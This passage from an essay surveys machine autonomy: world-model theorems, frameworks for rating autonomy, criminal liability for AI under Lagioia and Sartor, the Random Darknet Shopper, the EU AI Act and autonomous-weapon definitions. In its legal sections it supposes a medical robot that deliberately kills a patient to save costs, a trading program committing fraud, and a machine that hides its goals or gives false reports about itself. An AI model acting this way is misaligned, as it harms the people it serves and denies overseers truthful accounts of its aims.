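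None of these assumptions concerns the agent's training or internal organisation. If they hold, an observer can estimate any of the probabilities, P, from the agent's choices alone, with an error no greater than:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. The robot achieves its goal if it presses a green button and the door then opens at most *r* times in ten pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens more than *r* times. It can't make the door open more often, so its best strategy is to press the button for the likelier outcome.

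| r | Door opens at most r times | Door opens more than r times | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green when *r* reaches 3, so an observer can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. An imperfect robot might switch a little early or late, so the estimate is less exact.

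For this door and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.22 when *n* is 11, 0.07 when *n* is 101, and 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. Longer goals can largely compensate for an agent's incompetence. At δ = 0.9, the agent needs only a tenth of a perfect agent's success rate, but when *n* is 1,001 an observer could still estimate the probability from its choices to within about 0.06.

The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the maximum error with *n* at 101 and δ at 0.1 would be nearly 0.005, or nearly five times the true probability. The agent might behave as if the door never opened and still meet the theorem's conditions.

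Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. To open a door in its next step, a robot has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, but not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, nobody can use its choices to put a meaningful limit on any of the probabilities.

They also tested the theory in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Training agents on longer records of random behaviour enabled them to handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. They still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result does not depend on perfectly uniform competence, at least in a small environment.

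*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the assumptions. It allows agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and environments that the agent cannot fully observe. The goals must still refer to what really happens, so an agent with a broken sensor might open the door without ever finding out that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result could fail. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, a perfect agent would not need to know anything about the world behind its observations. Cifuentes also notes that the proof puts no penalty on slowness, and that adding one might make the result false.

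Cifuentes separately shows that an agent that doesn't choose at random must contain a model if it is competent at goals with two alternatives. This is a much smaller set of goals than the original theorem requires, so the result applies even to far less general agents.

The theorem restricts which combinations of skill and architecture are possible, but less than its title may suggest. Richens and colleagues say it proves that a model exists in the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, and not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. Engineers therefore cannot combine broad, long-range skill with an architecture that contains no information about the consequences of actions, but the theorem allows that information to be in an explicit map, trained weights or a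 table.

It also improves on an older argument. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which was meant to show that anything able to control a system is in some sense a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that a certain kind of controller follows a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state. For example, a heater jammed on follows such a rule without modelling the room.

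Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt and conclude that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a robot always sees a barometer fall just as rain starts. It can plan for rain without knowing whether the weather moves the needle or the reverse. But if somebody jams the needle, the robot needs to know this to predict whether it will still rain. Their conclusion suggests that adaptiveness has requirements beyond those of broad skill.

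### A machine left alone

A machine can act on its own without the skill to succeed. For example, a robot mower might handle 99% of unexpected events and damage something in the other 1%. In a walled garden with ten such events a summer, it would have about a 90% chance of doing no damage all summer (0.99^10). In a public park with 500, the chance would be less than 1%. The mower is equally independent in both places if nobody intervenes.

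Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues make the same point about engineered systems in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design* (2018). A designer can make almost any system highly autonomous, in their sense, by letting it decide everything and cutting it off from everyone else, but most systems would then perform badly. They also agree with an earlier researcher that a bacterium is more autonomous than a toddler, although the toddler is more intelligent.

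Skill matters more if the mower has to *remain* independent. If it drives into the pond, it will stop mowing, and if it runs over a picnic, the park keeper will probably start supervising it. In practice, therefore, lasting independence in a difficult environment depends on skill. A land mine can stay independent for decades without skill because it only has to wait.

### Other ways to divide autonomy

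Some definitions make success part of autonomy itself. *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy* (Antsaklis and Rahnama, 2018) defines autonomy as the ability to attain a set of goals under a set of uncertainties. By this definition, the mower has more autonomy in the garden than in the park, and a system gains autonomy when it can achieve more goals or cope with more uncertainty. The definition suits engineers who want to know whether a system will work. But it does not mention supervision, so a mower that could handle the park perfectly would arguably keep its autonomy even if the park keeper insisted on approving every turn.

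Beernaert and colleagues instead combine independence with the complexity of the task in a single score:

autonomy = I × (1 − e^(−C/λ))

Here I is independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, C is the complexity of the task, and λ is a benchmark level of complexity. In the simplest case, complexity is the number of ways the system could carry out the task. A machine that always labels bottles the same way is fully independent but gets a low score, because its task involves little choice.

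Two different machines can get the same score. If λ is 10, a fully independent machine doing a task of complexity 7 scores 0.50, and so does a machine with an independence of 0.5 doing a task of complexity 50. The second machine relies heavily on others and faces much harder decisions. Making either machine safer would require knowing its independence and its task complexity separately.

Complexity is also a property of the task, not the machine. Beernaert and colleagues assume that every system they rate performs satisfactorily, so the formula does not measure how well a machine does its job. They add that a machine's autonomy will decline as people's standards of complexity rise. If the benchmark doubled to 20, the first machine's score would fall from 0.50 to 0.30 even if the machine did not change. This fits how people talk about washing machines, which no longer seem very autonomous,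 but it makes scores from different decades hard to compare.

Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, adopts Scharre's three dimensions but refers to the "sophistication" of a machine's decision-making rather than its complexity. He gives priority to the third dimension, the type of function, which he divides into five areas: mobility, managing the machine's own condition, working with other machines or people, battlefield intelligence, and the use of force. A drone that navigates by itself raises fewer legal and ethical worries than one that selects targets by itself, even if both are equally independent and sophisticated.

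Two other frameworks cover AI more generally. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, rates capability by performance and generality, and treats autonomy as a further question about how people use a system. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents by four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how far an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is a useful addition because it distinguishes an agent that can only write advice from an equally skilled one that can also transfer money.

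| Division | Independence | Skills | Architecture | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Omicini | Separate | Separate | Separate | |
| Boulanin, following Scharre | Separate | Merged with architecture as "sophistication" | Merged with skills | Type of function |
| Beernaert and colleagues | Merged with task complexity in one score | Assumes they are adequate | Not measured | Task complexity |
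| Antsaklis and Rahnama | Not in the definition | Central | A means of achieving autonomy | Uncertainty |
| Morris and colleagues | Separate | Split into performance and generality | Not measured | |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Separate | Spread over generality, efficacy and goal complexity | Not measured separately | Power to affect the environment |

Only Sartor and Omicini treat architecture as a separate dimension. One practical reason to leave it out is that machines with different internal organisations can behave alike. Boulanin also reports that even the distinction between automatic, automated and autonomous systems has proved difficult to apply. But the learned reflex and the heating planner behaved alike only until the owner bought a new boiler. Anyone who expects a machine's circumstances to change therefore has good reason to ask about its architecture, even if it is hard to determine.

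### Dependence on others and goals of one's own

Even if the three dimensions are separate, they may leave out what matters most about autonomy. Pianca and Santucci argue that artificial autonomy requires interdependence with others. People become able to run their own lives partly by learning from parents, teachers and friends, and they still need other people afterwards. A care home robot that never asked for advice or responded to a resident's objections would score high on independence but would be a poor model of an autonomous member of society.

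The best reply is that independence concerns intervention by a particular party in a particular task. A robot may have learned everything it knows from nurses and still be able to serve breakfast without their approval. To play a duet, it may depend completely on a resident's cooperation, but the resident is not supervising it, and it can still be independent of the nurses. Interdependence may well be the best way for robots to acquire social skills, but it would then be a cause of skill, and the two dimensions would still be separate. The objection is more convincing as a warning not to treat maximum independence as an ideal.

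The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a fully autonomous machine must be able to change its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. This is close to the philosophical sense of autonomy. Many writers on AI doubt that a rational machine would ever change such a goal, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve the goal it already has. Totschnig replies that a general AI might revise its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. For example, a machine told to keep the household gods happy might learn that there are no household gods. It would then have to reinterpret its goal or give it up.

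A machine's ability to change its own goals can be treated as a feature of its architecture. Most adaptive machines revise their rules by a fixed standard, as the pedestrian crossing does. A machine of the kind Totschnig describes could revise the standard as well. This ability is separate from independence, since such a machine might still need a supervisor's approval for everything it did, while a land mine acts alone and has no goal to revise. The ability may not be entirely separate from skill. If Totschnig is right that a better understanding of the world can lead a machine to change its goals, machines with broad skills might be more likely to do so.

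## What each dimension changes in law and responsibility

Omicini asks in his slides who will take responsibility, under civil or criminal law, if something goes wrong with an autonomous machine. Sartor and Omicini intended their three dimensions to help answer this question for systems deployed in war.

Their abstract states this aim without attaching a legal question to each dimension. One can naturally infer from their definitions that independence bears on who could have intervened, cognitive skills on what people delegated and could foresee, and architecture on how anyone can explain the behaviour and prevent it from recurring. Sartor later made an argument of this last kind with Francesca Lagioia, also a legal scholar, in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019). They argue that the law may need to respond differently to a machine that causes harm on purpose.

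### Who could have intervened

Independence shifts attention from the moment of harm to the earlier decision to deploy the machine, but it does not remove people from the case. Suppose a hospital robot gives patients their medicines, and one patient dies after a dose. If a nurse has to approve every dose, she had a chance to prevent the death, and investigators will ask what she saw on her screen. If the robot works all night unwatched, they will focus on whoever decided to leave it unattended.

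The nurse's approval, like the charity director's clicks, is weak evidence of control if she had only four seconds to check each dose or could not see the patient's other medicines.

Lagioia and Sartor would restrict independence where a task may involve deliberately harming people, even lawfully. A robot guard on private land, for example, should wait for a human decision before using force on a suspected thief. They do not think this restriction can work as a general rule, because most useful jobs offer some opportunity for crime. A trading program could commit fraud, but requiring human approval for every trade would remove much of the reason for using it.

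### What people delegated and could foresee

A hospital delegates very little thinking when it tells its robot to give each patient the dose on the chart. If the chart is wrong, the fault probably lies with whoever wrote it. If the hospital instead asks the robot to choose the dose, it delegates a medical judgement, and responsibility then depends partly on whether the robot was good enough at such judgements to be relied on.

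Skill also affects what people can foresee, but not always in the same direction. *Legal Personhood*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Bologna, compares a washing machine with a program that trades shares. The washing machine carries out the cycle its user chose, while the trading program gathers market data, makes predictions and works out its own course of action, even though somebody else set its goal. The program's designers cannot list every situation in advance, as Rotolo also noted, so the thesis concludes that using such programs means accepting some risk of unpredictable behaviour.

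This is right about individual actions, but results can be easier to foresee than actions. Anyone can predict that a strong chess engine will beat a beginner, even without being able to predict every move. A bank may not know which shares its program will buy and still know that a program rewarded only for profit might break the rules. Low skill can also make harm more foreseeable. A farmer who knows that his weeding robot mistakes carrots for weeds in wet weather can foresee that it may spray the carrots when it rains.

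### Intended and accidental harm

Lagioia and Sartor compare two deaths caused by a medical robot. In the first, the robot follows the approved treatment but does not know about the patient's allergy. In the second, it knows about the allergy, predicts that the drug will kill the patient and gives the drug for that reason, perhaps to save the cost of expensive treatment. A human doctor would be guilty of homicide in the second case. Lagioia and Sartor argue that the two robots have different defects, even if nobody regards either as blameworthy.

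Their main reason is that the defects need different repairs. Engineers could prevent the accident by giving the robot better information or stopping it from using that drug. Better information would not fix the other robot, which already knew enough and might only become more efficient at killing. Engineers would have to change its goals or the means it will use to reach them, which they could do without restricting the drugs it can give.

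Lagioia and Sartor also argue that intended harm is more dangerous than accidental harm, because an accident needs unusual circumstances whereas deliberate harm only requires the machine to succeed. This is less convincing than their argument about repairs, because a clumsy machine in a crowded place can cause accidents every day in ordinary circumstances. The argument about repairs does not depend on how often each kind of harm occurs.

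### The mental element of a crime

Most serious crimes require an outward act (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*), such as intention or recklessness. Lagioia and Sartor argue that some machines can meet both. The act is the easier requirement, since a robot can break a window and a program can delete a file. For intentional crimes, the mental element requires awareness of the facts and the intention to act.

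Lagioia and Sartor divide awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. A self-driving car might detect a shape beside the road, classify it as a child running after a ball, and predict that the child will be in the car's path in two seconds. The car processes this information differently from a human driver, but they hold that both perform the same cognitive functions.

They define a mental state by its function in the system. A machine believes that a situation exists if the situation causes it to adopt an internal state that helps it behave as the situation requires. It has a goal if an internal state makes it tend towards a result until the result is achieved. An intention is a selected plan, as in a belief–desire–intention agent. For example, after searching for 15 minutes for the cheapest copy of a song, a program adopts the plan of buying from the seller with the best price.

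These definitions of belief and goal are so broad that a thermostat's closed switch arguably counts as both a belief that the room is cold and a goal of warming it. But the thermostat has no intention, because it does not choose between plans. Plan selection is therefore the part of the account that most distinguishes a killer from a faulty heater. It requires something close to teleology, and the intentional stance alone would not reveal it.

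Proving that a machine had an intention is harder than defining one. Lagioia and Sartor consider three methods:

- *Inspecting the machine.* This works if its plans are stored in a readable form and somebody saved a copy. With a deep neural network, investigators may not be able to find the relevant state.
- *Relying on the machine's own reports.* Its designers may have built it to conceal its goals, or it may give false reports when the truth would cost it money.
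- *Presuming intention from foresight.* Courts often presume that people intended a result if they acted with full awareness and the result was highly likely and foreseeable. Logs of a machine's predictions could supply similar evidence.

The presumption can blur a distinction that Lagioia and Sartor themselves recognise, between intending a result and merely predicting it. To find out whether the robot that carried samples intended to delay the porter on the ramp, investigators could give it a clear second route. If it takes that route, the delay was probably a side effect.

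### The Random Darknet Shopper

In November 2014, a group of artists had a program, the Random Darknet Shopper, buy things at random for an exhibition in Zurich. It had a budget of $100 in Bitcoin and made one purchase a week from a single marketplace on the hidden part of the web. Lagioia and Sartor list eight things it bought: fake designer jeans, a cap with a hidden camera, trainers, 200 cigarettes, a decoy letter for checking whether somebody is watching one's post, a set of fire-brigade master keys, a fake handbag and ten ecstasy pills.

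The prosecutor in St. Gallen seized the pills and the program. Three months later he dropped the case and returned the program to the artists. He reasoned that the public interest in the questions the exhibition raised justified showing the drugs. His decision therefore did not settle who would be liable for a similar purchase without an artistic purpose.

The Shopper was highly independent, because it chose its purchases without approval. It needed little skill beyond using one website. Its architecture had no evident representation of "ecstasy" as something to obtain, since it chose at random. By Lagioia and Sartor's definition, it bought drugs without intending to buy drugs in particular.

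An illegal purchase could be foreseeable even though nobody could have predicted which week the program would make it. If one in ten of the marketplace's listings were for drugs, eight random purchases would have a 57% chance of including drugs (1 − 0.9^8). If three in ten were, the chance would be 94%. Lagioia and Sartor likewise observe that the artists released the program where an unlawful result was highly probable, without limiting what it could buy.

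To find out who would be liable in less unusual cases, Lagioia and Sartor vary both the artists' state of mind and the program's abilities. Their scenarios reduce to this table:

| The artists' position | If the program lacks the mental element | If the program has the mental element |
|---|---|---|
| They intend or know that it will commit the crime | They are guilty of committing it through an "innocent agent" | They and the program would be accomplices if it were human |
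| They take an unreasonable risk | They are guilty only if the crime covers recklessness or negligence | The same |
| They plan one crime and the program commits another | They are guilty of the planned crime, and of the other if it was a probable consequence | The same |
| They neither intend the crime nor take an unreasonable risk | Nobody is guilty, though the artists may owe compensation | Only the program meets the requirements, and it is not guilty unless the law treats it as a legal person |

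The artists' liability differs little between the middle and right-hand columns. It depends mainly on what they intended and could foresee, which in turn depends more on the program's independence and skills than on its architecture. The program's own mental states matter most in the bottom row, where no human is guilty of anything.

Lagioia and Sartor call such cases a gap in criminal liability. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that such a gap need not be a problem. The table partly supports this, since people remain liable in many of the cases. But in Lagioia and Sartor's example, the crime of buying illegal drugs requires intention, so artists who were only careless might escape conviction.

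### Whether only people can answer to criminal law

One objection is that criminal law applies only to people, and to companies that act through people. Lagioia and Sartor set out the rationale that only humans have enough awareness and purpose to commit crimes, respond to reasons well enough to be responsible, and can understand a legal command and change their behaviour because of it. A dog that bites a postman meets none of these conditions, so the law deals with its owner.

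Lagioia and Sartor reply that these conditions concern abilities, not species, so a machine might meet them even though animals do not. The conditions also do not require the machine to have moral feelings. Lagioia and Sartor compare a machine without such feelings to a "partial psychopath", a person who understands rules and punishments but does not care about his victims. Courts generally hold such people responsible, although some scholars object that it is unfair to punish somebody who cannot grasp why an act is wrong. Lagioia and Sartor think this objection does not apply to machines unless machines have fundamental rights.

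Lagioia and Sartor also use a thin notion of legal personhood, in which being a person under criminal law only means having a legal duty whose breach leads to punishment. It does not imply dignity, a vote or the right to own a house. But they do not recommend punishing machines now, and call the idea "unneeded, outlandish, and merely speculative under the present circumstances".

Their reply refutes the claim that a machine could never meet the conditions, but it gives little reason to make machines defendants. Fines could influence a program that plans ahead to maximise its funds, but its owner could usually change its goal directly. Fines would have no effect on the Random Darknet Shopper, which chooses at random.

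Lagioia and Sartor think putting pressure on owners is more promising, but argue that compensation alone is often not enough. Suppose a trading program makes £1,000 from each fraud, its victim loses £1,000, and investigators catch one fraud in five. If the owner only has to repay the victims of the frauds that are caught, each fraud costs the owner £200 on average and leaves a profit of £800. An additional fine would have to exceed £4,000 to make fraud unprofitable. The owner could then deduct each fine from the program's funds, so that a program built to maximise its funds would learn or calculate that fraud loses money. Compensation also does not cover crimes without an individual victim, such as the Shopper's purchase, or attempts that a nurse or somebody else stops in time.

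Lagioia and Sartor also suggest penalising people who fail to give a machine a "normative architecture", one that represents rules and is motivated to follow them. Such a machine might treat rules as absolute or be able to break them for a good reason. A car that can never cross a solid double line might hit a group of pedestrians instead of swerving around them. But a car that can weigh rules against other goals might break them for convenience, so Lagioia and Sartor would allow exceptions only in very limited circumstances. New criminal penalties would probably need legislation, because nobody should be punished for something that was not a crime when they did it.

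### What the EU counts as an AI system

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to their risks. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system must infer, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions from its inputs.

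Recital 12, which explains the definition, describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as an ability to learn that lets the system change while in use. The Act thus separates independence from one aspect of architecture, much as Sartor and Omicini do. The ability to infer is closest to a cognitive skill, although the Act sets no minimum competence for a system to count as AI.

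The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 confirm that adaptiveness is optional because the Act uses the word "may". Only systems that need full manual control fail the condition of autonomy. Since most software meets this condition, whether the Act covers a system depends mainly on the condition of inference. Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. If the Random Darknet Shopper only picked listings at random, it would therefore probably fall outside the definition despite its independence.

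The guidelines also exclude some programs that represent goals, such as a chess program that searches through moves and replies and judges positions by fixed rules rather than by learning from data. Lagioia and Sartor, by contrast, use IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example of a machine with goals, information and rational ways of achieving those goals. The learned heating reflex would probably count as AI even if it stores no goal, because it infers a starting time by a method learned in training. The EU definition does not use teleology to separate AI from other software, and its phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" would make it difficult to do so.

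This is sensible for a product safety law, since a trained network can harm people without representing any goal. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether a machine intended harm. The Act deals with independence mainly through later duties, such as the requirement that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems.

### Official definitions of autonomous weapons

Governments' definitions of autonomous weapons emphasise different dimensions. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) examines 12 definitions by states and international organisations, published between 2012 and 2020. It finds four recurring characteristics: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of the weapon.

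The US definition in their comparison dates from 2012. The Defense Department reissued the directive in January 2023 but kept the test of whether a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, and it doesn't require learning or a represented goal. The directive explicitly excludes mines, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a tripwire "selects" its victim. Separately from the definition, the directive requires new testing when a weapon's way of operating changes, for example through machine learning.

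The British definition of 2018 requires far more skill. An autonomous system must be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. Taddeo and Blanchard object that no existing system can do this. A government using this definition could therefore promise not to build autonomous weapons and still build weapons that find and attack targets on their own. The French definition has a similar weakness because it applies only to weapons with no link at all to the chain of command, and it includes a statement that these do not yet exist.

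| Definition | Independence | Skills | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some degree required | Must infer how to produce outputs | Adaptiveness optional |
| US directive, 2023 | Selects and engages targets without further intervention | Enough to select targets | Not in the definition |
| Red Cross, 2016 | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Enough to select targets | Not in the definition |
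| United Kingdom, 2018 | Need not depend on human oversight | Understands higher-level intent | Chooses between courses of action |
| France, 2016 | No human supervision at all | Moves, targets and fires | Probably learns |
| China, 2018 | No human intervention, and nobody can stop it | Not specified | Learns in ways that exceed human expectations |

Only the French and Chinese definitions stress adapting. Taddeo and Blanchard consider this a serious omission in the others, because learning makes a weapon harder to predict and complicates legal review. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. If a weapon learns to recognise vehicles during a war, the lawyers who approved it earlier have not reviewed the rule it now uses to choose targets.

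Taddeo and Blanchard also separate autonomy from human control. A weapon may select and attack targets by itself while an officer watches with a stop button. The weapon acts without intervention unless she presses the button, but she still has some control. The Chinese definition excludes such weapons because it covers only those that nobody can stop. The button matters a great deal for responsibility, provided that the officer has enough time and information to use it.

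Under their own definition, a weapon must at least be able to change its internal states to achieve a goal without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Its purpose must be to exert physical force, and it must be able to identify, select or attack a target by itself. Human control is not part of the definition, because a state may deploy the same weapon with or without it.

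Taddeo and Blanchard's definition covers architecture better than the official definitions do, but its minimum requirement is vague. They exclude land mines as merely reactive, yet some mines have a timer that disarms them after a set period. Such a mine changes its own internal state without anyone's intervention, and its designers gave it the timer for a purpose. Whether it meets the requirement depends on whether "a given goal" means one that the weapon itself represents or only one that its designers had in mind.
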